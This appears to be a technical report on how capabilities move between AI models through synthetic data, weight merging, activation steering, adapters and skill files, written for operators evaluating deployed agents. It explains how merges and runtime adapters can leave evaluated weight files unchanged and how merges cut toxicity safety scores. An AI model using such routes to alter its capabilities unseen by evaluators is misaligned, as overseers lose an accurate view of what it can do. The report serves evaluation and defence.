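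Models trained on these collections can then become sources themselves. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3, whose developers used OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, in their training recipe. Anyone who generates data with Olmo 3 adds another step to the chain of sources. Li and colleagues' method can trace these steps only where someone recorded them, so it cannot recover a source that a dataset's makers forgot or chose to conceal.

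### From Kimi K2.5 to Inkling and beyond

The best-documented case of generated data losing its model's name involves Inkling, the first model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, released on July 15, 2026. The company trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. It says on its announcement page that it then began turning this base model into a useful assistant by fine-tuning it on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". The news site Axios reported this in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

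This disclosure covers only part of the process. The word "including" implies at least one other model, which the company does not name. Most of the computing power in this stage went into reinforcement learning, partly in synthetic environments and partly with automated graders. In the announcement, the company does not identify the models used for the environments or the graders either.

Thinking Machines Lab's formal documents already omit the name of the model that generated the data. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes some of the training data as "synthetically generated or augmented", and Kimi K2.5 appears there only as a competitor in a table of test scores. The company's *Training Data Documentation* confirms that it generates and uses synthetic data, but doesn't name a generator either. It covers the company's general practices rather than any single model. The programmer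 Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in that document (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

Two weeks later the company released a smaller model, Inkling-Small. It had said in July that the two models share a post-training stack, the methods and software used after pre-training. This does not establish whether Inkling-Small also trained on the Kimi data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats the earlier wording about synthetic data, and its score table no longer includes Kimi K2.5.

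The company recommends Inkling-Small for grading and for "generating synthetic data for other models". Suppose the company in the running example downloads a coding dataset that was generated this way and is labeled with Inkling-Small's name. The engineer looks up Inkling-Small's model card and learns that some of the model's training data was synthetic. To learn more about where that data came from, the engineer would have to read the launch announcement for a different model and notice one sentence near the end.

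Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a longer chain, from American models through Chinese open-weight ones and back to American developers. The link from Kimi to Inkling is publicly documented, but the one from Claude to Kimi rests on Anthropic's allegation against Moonshot. Toner noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that public information does not show how much such distillation has helped Chinese developers.

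No one outside Thinking Machines knows how much Inkling gained from Kimi K2.5. In the company's comparison, Inkling scores 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified against Kimi's 76.8%, and 63.8% against 51.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It trails Kimi on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, when both use tools (46.0% against 50.2%). Inkling could not have got its lead on Terminal-Bench simply by copying Kimi. To isolate Kimi's contribution, the company would have to repeat the reinforcement learning on a version of Inkling not trained on the synthetic data.

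### Models that give another model's name

A model trained on generated data sometimes seems to keep a trace of the source. Kimi K2.5 has replied to "hi" by introducing itself as Claude, according to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong. The survey covered 102 models with no system prompt, the standing instructions that usually tell a model its name. Of these, 38 gave another model's name at least once. Kimi K2.5 did so 39% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale 77%.

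Whether a model keeps giving the same wrong name is more informative than how often it gives a wrong one. In another survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time, but its answers were spread across more than a dozen names, so they don't point to a particular source. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, they said Claude about 95 to 100% of the time.

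Lambert explains this as a by-product of fine-tuning on another model's text, since phrases that recur in the training data recur in the student's output. That fits the allegation against Moonshot, but the three Kimi models are not independent evidence. Moonshot built K2.5 on top of K2, as its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains, so the habit may have been learned once and carried over.

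A model can also pick up another model's name without distillation, because the web is full of chatbot conversations. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* mentions both explanations, distillation and web text, for two newer models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. When asked in Chinese who it was, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another, but few people would conclude from this that Anthropic had trained it on both.

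A model's correct answer about its own name proves even less. Krishna and Jain (2026) found in *STEMMA* that, under adversarial questioning, the rate of wrong names fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. They suspect that the developers had trained the newer versions more firmly in their own identity. The drop in wrong names did not come with a loss of capability, since K2.6 beats K2.5 on both coding benchmarks in Thinking Machines' comparison.

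A student model may also never learn its teacher's name. Lambert thinks students pick up "I'm Claude" mainly from a teacher's reasoning text. If so, a student trained only on visible actions, as some of Kopiczko and colleagues' students were, could gain a lot of capability without picking up the name.

### What limits the transfer

An unnamed source model can pass on only what remains in the finished dataset. In *Gym-Anything*, filters removed about a quarter of the proposed tasks. Kimi K2.5 then attempted each remaining training task up to four times, but its roughly 2,000 successes cover at most about a fifth of those tasks, so the student had no demonstrations for the rest. However, filtering for success doesn't exclude any particular source model, and filtering for content can miss traits, as a later section explains.

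Quantity matters too. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the student on different amounts of data and found that each doubling added about 3.5 points to its average score. With all the data, the gain was 9.8 points. If f is the fraction of the data used, their trend is roughly

gain ≈ 9.8 + 3.5 · log₂ f

so half the data would give a gain of about 6.3 points, and a quarter about 2.8. The formula holds only for the range they tested, from a quarter upwards. It also describes a smaller dataset, which is not quite the same as a diluted one. To measure dilution, researchers would keep the generated examples fixed and add more and more data from elsewhere.

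Rare skills can disappear when data passes through several generations of models, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose one in 1,000 of a teacher's solutions uses an unusual debugging technique. A student trained on 1,000 of these solutions uses each technique exactly as often as it appeared in them, then writes 1,000 solutions to train the next student, and so on. By chance, one of these datasets may not include the technique, and after that no later student can learn it. The table gives the probability that the technique has been lost, first with no filter and then with a filter that is twice as likely to keep solutions that use it, because they work better.

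| Datasets so far | Technique lost, no filter | Technique lost, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 53% | 18% |
| 3 | 63% | 19% |

Checking solutions protects rare skills that help solve the tasks, though not skills that the checker fails to reward. Keeping the original solutions in every later dataset would prevent further losses, but it could not recover a technique missing from the first dataset.

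Real datasets show some signs of narrowing. Li and colleagues sampled 570,000 instructions from datasets at the start of the trail and measured their diversity with the Vendi score, a rough count of the different kinds of item in a collection. Their sample scored 452, while OpenThoughts3, with 1.2 million examples, scored 133. Some of this gap surely reflects subject matter, since OpenThoughts3 concentrates on reasoning. A more diverse dataset is also not necessarily better for training.

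Finally, the student itself limits how much capability passes. After training, Aggarwal and colleagues' student passed 7.6% of tasks in programs with simple screens but only 1.3% in visually complex ones. Kimi K2.5 did about as well in the complex programs as elsewhere. The student also generalised poorly. When they trained it on only some of the programs, it achieved 65 to 87% of the full improvement on those programs, but 22 to 27% on the others.

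A student's score is a poor clue to which model taught it, because a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a stronger student. In a smaller test on four programs, a student trained on data from Kimi K2.5 scored 25.3, while one trained on data from Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.3, even though Kimi itself scored 39.8 and Opus 53.5. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that access to Kimi's full reasoning may explain the difference.

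A fleet operator can still measure a dataset's effect on a model without knowing which model generated the data. *OpenDataArena* (2025) fine-tuned the same few base models on each of more than 120 datasets, using the same settings, and compared the results on 22 benchmarks. An operator could do this on a small scale by training a spare copy of its own base model on the downloaded files and rerunning its full set of capability tests, including those that seem unrelated to the data. Comparing the copy's scores with the original's would show what the model gains from the files.

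## What can merging carry from one model's weights into another's?

The engineer in the running example made the agent more capable by training it, but with open-weight models, merging is faster. If another developer has published a stronger coding model fine-tuned from the same base model, the engineer can download it and combine its weights with the agent's. The merged model costs no more to run than either of the originals. A company's logs of datasets and training jobs would show no sign of the merge, and the merged file need not list the models that went into it. A later section covers how far tests can identify them.

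Merging requires the donor's full weights, so an outsider cannot merge a closed model such as Claude into an agent. But they can merge in an open model whose developer trained it on Claude's answers. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe merging as a mainstream part of language model development. Merged models have topped public leaderboards, and toolkits such as MergeKit let people with little expertise make them.

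### The arithmetic of a merge

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model. To merge several fine-tuned models, you multiply each task vector by a number λ, which sets its strength, and add the results to the base:

merged = base + Σ λᵢ(fine-tunedᵢ − base)

Suppose a model has only three weights. One developer fine-tuned it for coding and another for writing reports, and the engineer merges the two versions with λ = 0.5 for coding and λ = 0.2 for reports.

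| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Coding task vector | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Report task vector | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 × coding vector | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 × report vector | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Merged model | 1.2 | 2.06 | 0.42 |

A real model has billions of weights, but the calculation is the same for each one. People usually choose the λs by trying several values and testing the results.

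Raising λ too far can reduce skill. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) multiplied the difference between an instruction-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights by λ. The score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions about things like format and length, fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2.

The subtraction works between any two versions of a model, not just a fine-tuned model and its base. If B is version A after extra training, then B − A is what that training changed, and anyone can try adding it to a third model, C. Most of the experiments below do this.

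### Why the models usually share a base

It is not obvious that adding up weights should give a working model. One reason it can is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. Imagine the loss as the height of a landscape in which every point is a possible set of weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually stay in the same valley, so the points between them are low too. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. Two models θ₁ and θ₂ have it if the loss L on the straight line between them never rises more than a small amount ε above the worse of the two:

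L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) ≤ max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂)) + ε, for every α from 0 to 1

Song and Zheng also give a bound for the simplest merge, a plain average of two models' weights. If the loss is smooth, the averaged model's loss exceeds the mean of the two original losses by at most (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where K limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples this bound, so it is useful only for models whose weights are close together.

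The other reason is the order of a network's units. Renumbering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. In one model, unit 1 might respond to opening brackets and unit 2 to variable names, while a model trained separately might have them the other way round. Averaging unit 1 with unit 1 would mix brackets with variable names. A layer of just ten units has over 3.6 million possible orderings, so two independently trained models are very unlikely to share one. Fine-tuned models keep the order of their base model.

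Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, checked this on two models that different organisations had fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-Base. They compared the models' weights to find the reordering of one model's units that best matched the other's, and the best match always left every unit where it was.

A shared base does not guarantee a good merge. According to Song and Zheng, predicting a merge's quality without performing it is an open problem, so someone has to make the merged model and test it.

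### Interference, and what TIES, DARE and SLERP change

In the worked example, the two task vectors move the third weight in opposite directions, so each cancels part of the other's change, which is called interference. When interference affects many weights, the merged model can be worse at both tasks than the models it came from.

TIES first trims each task vector by setting its smallest entries to zero. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages only the entries with that sign. Suppose trimming removes none of the example's non-zero entries. On the third weight, −0.2 is larger in magnitude than 0.1, so TIES discards the report-writing model's 0.1 and keeps the coding change in full. The combined vector is (0.4, 0.3, −0.2).

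DARE instead drops a random share p of a task vector's entries and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps each entry the same on average. With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.4 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 4.0. If two task vectors are both treated this way, both keep their entries at only about 1% of the weights they had both changed, so they rarely interfere with each other. The method relies on most of a task vector's entries being unnecessary.

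SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) merges two models' weights along an arc rather than a straight line. The midpoint of a straight line between two vectors is usually shorter than either of them, which can weaken the merged model's internal signals. For two vectors of length 1 at right angles, the ordinary average has length 0.71 and the SLERP midpoint has length 1. SLERP handles two models at a time, and for closely related models it gives nearly the same result as a straight line.

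### How much reasoning can a vector carry?

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate what reinforcement learning adds to a model. They took two versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, one by ordinary fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's should cancel what both had learned from the problems and leave the effect of reinforcement learning. They added this difference, the reasoning vector, to the standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 at two sizes and tested the resulting models on GSM8K.

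| Model | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 45.1% | 55.3% |
| With the vector | 47.7% | 58.9% |
| With the vector and the prompt "Think step by step" | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| Reinforcement-learning donor, with the prompt | 46.8% | 57.3% |

The smaller model's reported gain is 4.9 points, from 45.1% to 50.0%, but the vector alone accounts for only 2.6 of them. The other 2.3 came when the researchers added the prompt to think step by step. That prompt might have helped the original model just as much, but the researchers did not test this, so the results don't show how much the vector adds to a model that already has the prompt.

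The subtraction experiment has a similar flaw. When Zbeeb and colleagues subtracted the vector from the smaller model, its score fell to 33.4%, which they compare with the original 45.1%. But they measured the 33.4% with the prompt and the 45.1% without it. A fairer comparison uses the prompt both times, with 33.4% after subtracting the vector and 50.0% after adding it. The difference is large, but some of it may not be specific to this vector, since subtracting a random vector of the same size could also lower the score.

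All these results come from single runs. In a separate robustness test, the same original model scored 45.7% on GSM8K and the version with the vector and prompt scored 49.4%, a gain of 3.7 points rather than 4.9. The vector had its largest effect on BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where it raised the smaller model's score from 6.7% to 16.9%. The model also formatted its answers more consistently with the vector, so part of that gain may come from answers that were easier to grade.

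The donor in this experiment was barely better than the model that received the vector. Horoi and colleagues used a much stronger donor, Nemotron-Nano, which Nvidia had built by adding reasoning training to Llama-3.1-Instruct. They subtracted Llama-3.1-Instruct's weights from Nemotron-Nano's and added the difference to Tulu3-8B, which the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned separately from the same base model. They also tried aligning the models first, by rotating and rescaling Tulu3's internal coordinates to match Llama's.

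| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 | 39.6 | 4.6 | 23.6 | 83.5 | 28.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 91.4 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 79.0 | 31.9 |
| Tulu3 with the vector | 83.4 | 55.9 | 49.0 | 59.7 | 29.2 |
| Same, aligned by weights | 83.8 | 61.2 | 49.2 | 60.1 | 29.2 |
| Same, aligned by activations | 85.8 | 56.7 | 50.2 | 80.1 | 12.5 |

The first three columns are hard tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning. Plain addition raised Tulu3's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 4.6% to 55.9%. Its mean score across the study's six reasoning tests rose from 20.7% to 62.8%, compared with 68.5% for Nemotron-Nano. (The paper's own averages are 29.3%, 63.3% and 69.7%, which do not match its individual scores.) On either set of figures, the merge closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the two models without any training. Few of the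 distillation experiments described earlier came close to that share.

Alignment added little to the reasoning scores. The weight-aligned version beat Nemotron-Nano on AIME by less than three points, which could easily be chance.

The last two columns show the losses from merging. Tulu3's score on IFEval fell by 24 points after plain addition. Aligning by activations, the signals that pass between a network's layers, preserved most of its IFEval score but more than halved its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

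### Skill vectors for tool use

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, transferred a skill closer to what agents in a fleet do. The skill was carrying out requests with online services when the model saw only the services' names and had to remember how each one worked. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the documentation for one category of services, Movies, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to complete requests with those services. Their skill vector was the difference between the weights before and after reinforcement learning.

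For 20 other categories, they fine-tuned the model on the documentation alone and added the vector from Movies with λ = 1. The average success rate rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved. In Advertising, the rate rose from 0% to 16.7%. These figures are averages over three runs.

One example suggests that the vector contributed error handling. A user asked the model to download an Instagram post, but the account was private and the service returned an error. The model without the vector recalled the right service but responded to the error by calling nonexistent tools, whereas the model with the vector handled the error.

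During the reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini simulated the online services and GPT-4.1 judged whether the model had satisfied the request. Both OpenAI models therefore helped shape the skill, but the finished vector contains no record of them.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the transfer works because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between the two kinds of training was close to zero in almost every layer, whereas two separate rounds of fine-tuning were clearly correlated. If the changes hardly overlap, adding a skill should do little damage to the facts the model has just learned. The measurements come mainly from one model family at one size, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

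Adding the skill vector after fine-tuning worked better than adding it before. In a test of answering questions about ten long documents from memory, the model scored 32.9% with no vector, 36.5% with the vector added before fine-tuning, and 44.6% with it added afterwards. A team that evaluated its model after fine-tuning and then added a skill vector would have evaluated the weaker version.

Running reinforcement learning directly on those ten documents did only slightly better, reaching 46.2% after 91 minutes per document on eight high-end chips. On the full set of 50 documents, the vector raised the score from 30.1% to 38.1%. The vector helped less when the model had been trained on more passages. It raised the score on questions about the material from 39.7% to 56.9% after training on a single short passage, but only from 43.4% to 49.2% after training on 2,067 passages.

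### Moving a skill into a model of a different shape

All the merges described so far needed models with the same architecture. If one model's layers have 768 units and another's have 896, their weight tables have different sizes and can't be added entry by entry. Padding the smaller table with zeros makes the sizes match, but the merge then combines weights from units that do unrelated things.

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, get around this by looking at what a task vector does to a model's activations. Their method, THESEUS, runs the same examples through both models and records the activations entering and leaving each layer. It then finds the rotations that best line up one model's activations with the other's, and uses them to translate the task vector:

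τ_B = R_out · τ_A · R_inᵀ

Here τ_A is the source model's change to a layer, and τ_B is the translated change for the target. R_in and R_out convert the source's incoming and outgoing activations into the target's coordinates. Read from right to left, the formula converts the target's input into the source's coordinates, applies the source's change, and converts the result back.

Suppose the source layer has two inputs and two outputs, the target layer has three of each, and units 1 and 2 in the source correspond to units 2 and 3 in the target. If fine-tuning strengthened the source's connection from input 1 to output 2 by 0.4, THESEUS strengthens the target's connection from input 2 to output 3 by 0.4. Real alignments blend many units instead of matching them one to one.

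The researchers first tested this on image classifiers, moving skills from ViT-B/16 to a wider model, ViT-B/16+. Over eight tasks, such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs, the target's average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Fine-tuning the target directly raised it to 90.4%, so the transfer achieved about a third of the gain from fine-tuning. Padding with zeros gave no improvement (58.5%). When the target was also deeper, with 24 layers to the source's 12, they filled in the missing layers by crudely interpolating between the source's layers, and accuracy still rose from 73.6% to 80.2%.

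They then moved changes from T5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to the smaller T5-Large. The tasks involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They froze each model and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. With 20 batches of examples, the average score was 57.9% without the transferred change and 79.9% with it. With 100 batches, the scores were closer, at 81.9% and 85.8%, because the classifier could learn most of the task from the extra examples.

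This is good evidence that merging no longer strictly requires a shared architecture. But classifying images and sentences is very different from agentic coding, and the two language models belong to the same family. The researchers also tested several strengths for each transferred change and reported the best. The results give defenders a reason not to rule out a donor just because its weights are the wrong shape, but they do not show that an agent's skills would transfer as well.

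Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave the weights alone and alter the activations while the model is running. Their Master Key Hypothesis is that a capability corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and that a simple linear map can carry this direction into another model. To find it, they run the same prompts through two versions of a source model, one that shows the capability and one that does not, and summarise the difference in activations at each layer. They fit a map from the source's activations to the target's and use it to translate the difference into a vector v. As the target writes, they change its activations h at each layer to

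h/‖h‖ + α · v/‖v‖

and rescale the result to the original length of h. The number α sets the strength of the push.

In their most striking result, they applied a direction for mathematical reasoning from Qwen3-4B to the base version of Qwen3-14B. The larger model's score on AGIEval Math rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% scored by the developers' own post-trained 14B model. Beating that score is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the post-trained 4B model scored 75.6% on the same test. When they instead estimated the direction from a few examples of the test itself, the larger model scored only 64.1%.

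In another experiment, a direction for step-by-step reasoning from Qwen1.5-14B raised Qwen1.5-7B from 8.0% to 20.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Asking the 7B model to reason step by step gave 17.9%, so most of the gain was available from a prompt. The method did little when the target lacked the ability. Using a larger Gemma model, it raised the small Gemma-2-2B from 5.8% to 9.5% on GSM8K, less than the 13.3% reached with a prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method can bring out a dormant ability but cannot add one the target lacks.

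If so, the 14B base model already had the mathematical ability, and an evaluator who tested it with a step-by-step prompt would have underestimated that ability by ten points. Adding the vector also leaves the weights file unchanged, as does using an adapter, which the next section covers.

### Are merged models as safe as their parents?

Hu and colleagues studied how merging an instruction-tuned model with its own base, which people do to make the model less overconfident, affects safety. They tested nine mixtures for each of two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, barely changed. Gemma scored between 56.2% and 58.8% and Qwen between 58.4% and 62.5% across the whole range, including the unmerged parents.

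The result for toxic text was very different. With a mixture of 10% base model and 90% instruction-tuned model, Gemma's safety score on ToxiGen fell from 86.4% to 58.2%, and Qwen's fell from 82.8% to 58.1%. At the same setting, a merged Gemma scored 76.2% on IFEval, compared with 77.1% before the merge. Tests of only its usefulness and hazardous knowledge would have shown almost no change, despite the large drop in safety on ToxiGen.

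Hu and colleagues argue that such merges pose no new risk to the public, because anyone can already download the base model and a merge should be at least as safe. Their results roughly support this, although some of the Qwen mixtures scored up to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen. The argument is less reassuring for a fleet operator, who approved the instruction-tuned model for its agents rather than the base model. A merge can be as safe as the base model and still be less safe than the model the operator approved.

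The flat WMDP scores are also weak evidence about merging in a more capable donor. A base model and its instruction-tuned version get most of their knowledge from the same pre-training, so neither had much hazardous knowledge that the other lacked. The mathematics scores in Horoi and colleagues' experiment show how different the result can be when the donor has a skill that the recipient lacks. To test whether hazardous knowledge transfers in the same way, researchers would need a donor that scores far higher on WMDP than the recipient, and would have to measure the recipient's score before and after the merge.

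A merged model can outperform both of its parents, so testing the parents does not set an upper limit on its capabilities. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma's base model scored 42.4% and its instruction-tuned version 39.8%, but one mixture of the two scored 44.3%. A merge can also fail a safety test that each of its parents passes, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*.

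Ordinary merges in the same study gave harmful responses at rates close to their parents'. Two Llama 3 models that responded harmfully to 1.0% and 1.9% of harmful requests produced a merged model that did so 3.1% of the time. Two Mistral models did so 25.0% and 21.9% of the time, and their merge 24.0%. These tests measure how often a model complies with harmful requests but not how competent its answers are, which is where a more capable donor would matter.

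## What do adapters and skill files add to a model that has already been evaluated?

Adapters and skill files may let an agent complete tasks that its model failed in evaluation. The agent loads them when it runs, and the evaluated weights file stays unchanged. Fine-tuning and merging produce a new weights file, so an operator can see that the model has changed by comparing files, but this comparison won't reveal an added adapter or skill file.

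### How a LoRA works

Each layer of a language model multiplies its incoming activations by matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in such a matrix, W. LoRA leaves W alone, trains two thin matrices called B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the rank, chosen by the developer. Most versions also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor. Training usually starts with B set to zero, so a new adapter has no effect on the model until training changes B.

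Suppose W is a 3 × 3 matrix and the rank is 1. If B is the column (0.1, 0, −0.2) and A is the row (1, 0, 2), their product is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

Here six stored numbers describe nine changes, which saves little. The saving is much larger for a 4096 × 4096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original. However, every row of the change has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows of A, which restricts what training can do. A higher rank loosens this restriction. In *GRAFT*, Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 28 public text adapters for the model Qwen2.5-7B. The most common rank was 16, but some adapters had a rank of 128, at which B and A together would be 6.25% of the size of the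 same matrix.

An operator can add BA to W permanently, which amounts to merging in a task vector. Keeping the two apart has a practical advantage, because the output for an activation x splits into two parts:

W′x = Wx + B(Ax)

A server can therefore keep one copy of the base model in memory alongside many adapters. For every request, it computes Wx and adds B(Ax) from the adapter specified in the request. The company's coding agent and its report-writing agent can share a server and still behave as two different models. An eight-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes 16 GB. If each adapter were 0.8% of that size, the base model and ten adapters would take about 17.3 GB, compared with 160 GB for ten separate models.

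### How many combinations would an operator run?

An operator learns little about these agents by approving the base model, because none of them runs the base model alone. Ten adapters give ten models with one adapter each and 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs. Since each adapter can be on or off, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations with at least one adapter. An eleventh adapter would add another 1,024.

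Most of these combinations would never run. Normally each request uses one adapter, so the operator has ten models to test, plus the base if any agent uses it alone. A few pairs are plausible, such as a coding adapter with one that teaches the company's writing style. Larger combinations are less attractive because all the adapters change the same weights and can interfere with one another, as happens when models are merged.

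Software that mixes adapters automatically is harder to test. Dinh and colleagues describe two earlier systems that do this. LoraHub combines existing adapters for a new task by searching for the best strength for each, and LoRA-Flow varies the strengths between layers and as the model generates text. With variable strengths, even a single pair of adapters gives a continuous range of models, so an evaluator would have to test the whole mixing system on the tasks it will handle. It is much easier for an operator without such a system to have the server refuse any untested adapter or pair.

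### Moving an adapter to a different base model

An adapter's A matrix is fitted to the activations of one base model. In another model, the same positions in the activations can carry different information, even if the layers are the same size. An operator that changes its base model therefore has to replace or convert its adapters.

One way to convert an adapter for a new base model is to generate data and retrain. In Trans-LoRA, described by Dinh and colleagues, the old base model and its adapter act as the teacher. The method starts from a few example tasks, generates more, filters them, and uses them to train a new adapter on the new base. This is distillation, and the new adapter's training data comes largely from a model.

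Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-LoRA* that this takes about as long as training the original adapter, so they convert the weights directly instead. Their method works on ordinary language-model adapters, whereas the earlier LoRA-X worked only on specially designed ones, mainly in image generators. Cross-LoRA finds the most important directions in each base model's weight matrices, aligns one model's directions with the other's, and projects the adapter onto the result. The conversion needs no training data and takes up to 20 minutes on a small graphics card.

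The converted adapters had little effect on accuracy. Xia and colleagues tested them on four target models with four multiple-choice tests, and accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in 13 of the 16 cases. The best result was for Gemma-2-2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where accuracy rose from 71.4% to 75.2%, compared with 73.6% for an adapter trained directly on Gemma.

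Across all 16 cases, the converted adapters raised scores by 0.5 points on average and the directly trained ones by 0.8. Because direct training added so little, these tests are a poor measure of how much skill a conversion loses. The clearest loss was for LLaMA-3.2-3B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where the directly trained adapter raised accuracy from 56.6% to 60.9% but the converted one raised it only to 56.7%.

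GRAFT, from November 2026, uses an old adapter as the starting point for more training. Dinh and colleagues moved adapters from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also reads images. They ran the same text through both models and fitted a matrix T that converts the new model's activations into approximately those of the old one. The adapter then starts with

A′ = ATᵀ

and an unchanged B. The researchers trained it on the new task and folded T into the finished file, which works like any other adapter for the new model.

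On ten text tasks, these adapters averaged 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for adapters trained from scratch with the same number of passes through the data. The largest gain was from 79.0% to 83.6%, and the score on one task fell by about a point. The two groups also differed in rank and in which matrices they adapted, which could explain some of the gap. All the adapters had trained on the new task before the test, so the scores do not measure how much of the old skill remained after the move.

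GRAFT also selects the old adapter automatically by comparing a description of the new task with descriptions drawn from the adapters' model cards. A company using such a system could build on a stranger's adapter that no employee chose. The system records which adapter it started from, so the company could find out later if it kept that record.

On this evidence, an adapter transfers little ability to a different base model unless someone retrains it. Operators checking for unexpected abilities should therefore look first at adapters made for the base model they already use.

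### Skill files written with a stronger model's help

The engineer could also leave the weights unchanged and have a stronger model write instructions for the company's agent. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A weak student agent attempts a task. If the student fails, a stronger teacher attempts the same task, and an editing agent, also running on the teacher's model, compares the two trajectories and writes a rule. The student then tries again with the rule in its prompt. The system keeps the rule only if the student now succeeds, and allows up to three attempts at writing it.

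The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter student, with Qwen3.7-plus as its teacher. All scores are on tasks that were not used to write the rules.

| Test | Kind of task | Without skill file | With skill file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Answering questions from search results | 68.1% | 79.2% |
| SpreadsheetBench | Editing spreadsheets | 9.3% | 24.3% |
| DocVQA | Reading scanned documents | 86.9% | 89.3% |
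| LiveMath | Research-level mathematics questions | 22.4% | 54.8% |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text simulation | 30.6% | 86.6% |
| Average | | 43.5% | 66.8% |

The skill files for all five tests together contain 38 rules and about 3,000 words. The one for ALFWorld, which produced the largest gain, has only four rules. A larger student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved its average score from 57.9% to 74.6% with ChatGPT-5.5 as its teacher, so the student and teacher need not come from the same family. Each score comes from a single run, but most of these gains are too large for chance to explain.

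It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the teacher. When the researchers withheld the teacher's trajectories and used only the student's failures, the smaller student still averaged 62.1%. But the stronger model probably still wrote the rules, because the editing agent ran on the teacher's model and the researchers do not describe replacing it for this test. The result therefore does not establish that the student could have achieved most of the improvement without the teacher.

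As with training on failed trajectories, the teacher could be useful even on tasks it failed. It solved an average of 46% of the tasks the student had failed, and about 39% of the accepted rules came from tasks that both had failed.

People also write skill files. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found about two million skills in public collections and tested human-curated ones on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness. Adding these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and from 29.5% to 48.4% on the seven cybersecurity tasks. An evaluation of hacking ability that leaves out skill files could therefore seriously underestimate a deployed agent. In the same harness, MiniMax M3 with skill files scored 53.0%, slightly above the much stronger GPT-5.5 without them (51.5%).

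All three agents tested scored 8 to 12 points lower when they had to write their own skill files before starting than when they had none. Some of the files contained errors stated as fact, and some agents never found the files they had written. Unlike the student in SKILL-KD, these agents could not test each rule on a scored task and discard it if it failed.

### Memories from a stronger agent

A memory differs from a skill file mainly in how the agent gets it. The software searches a store of past experience and puts the closest matches into the prompt. *DuoMem* (2026) reports that a teacher's memories for a whole set of tasks fit into text files of a few megabytes.

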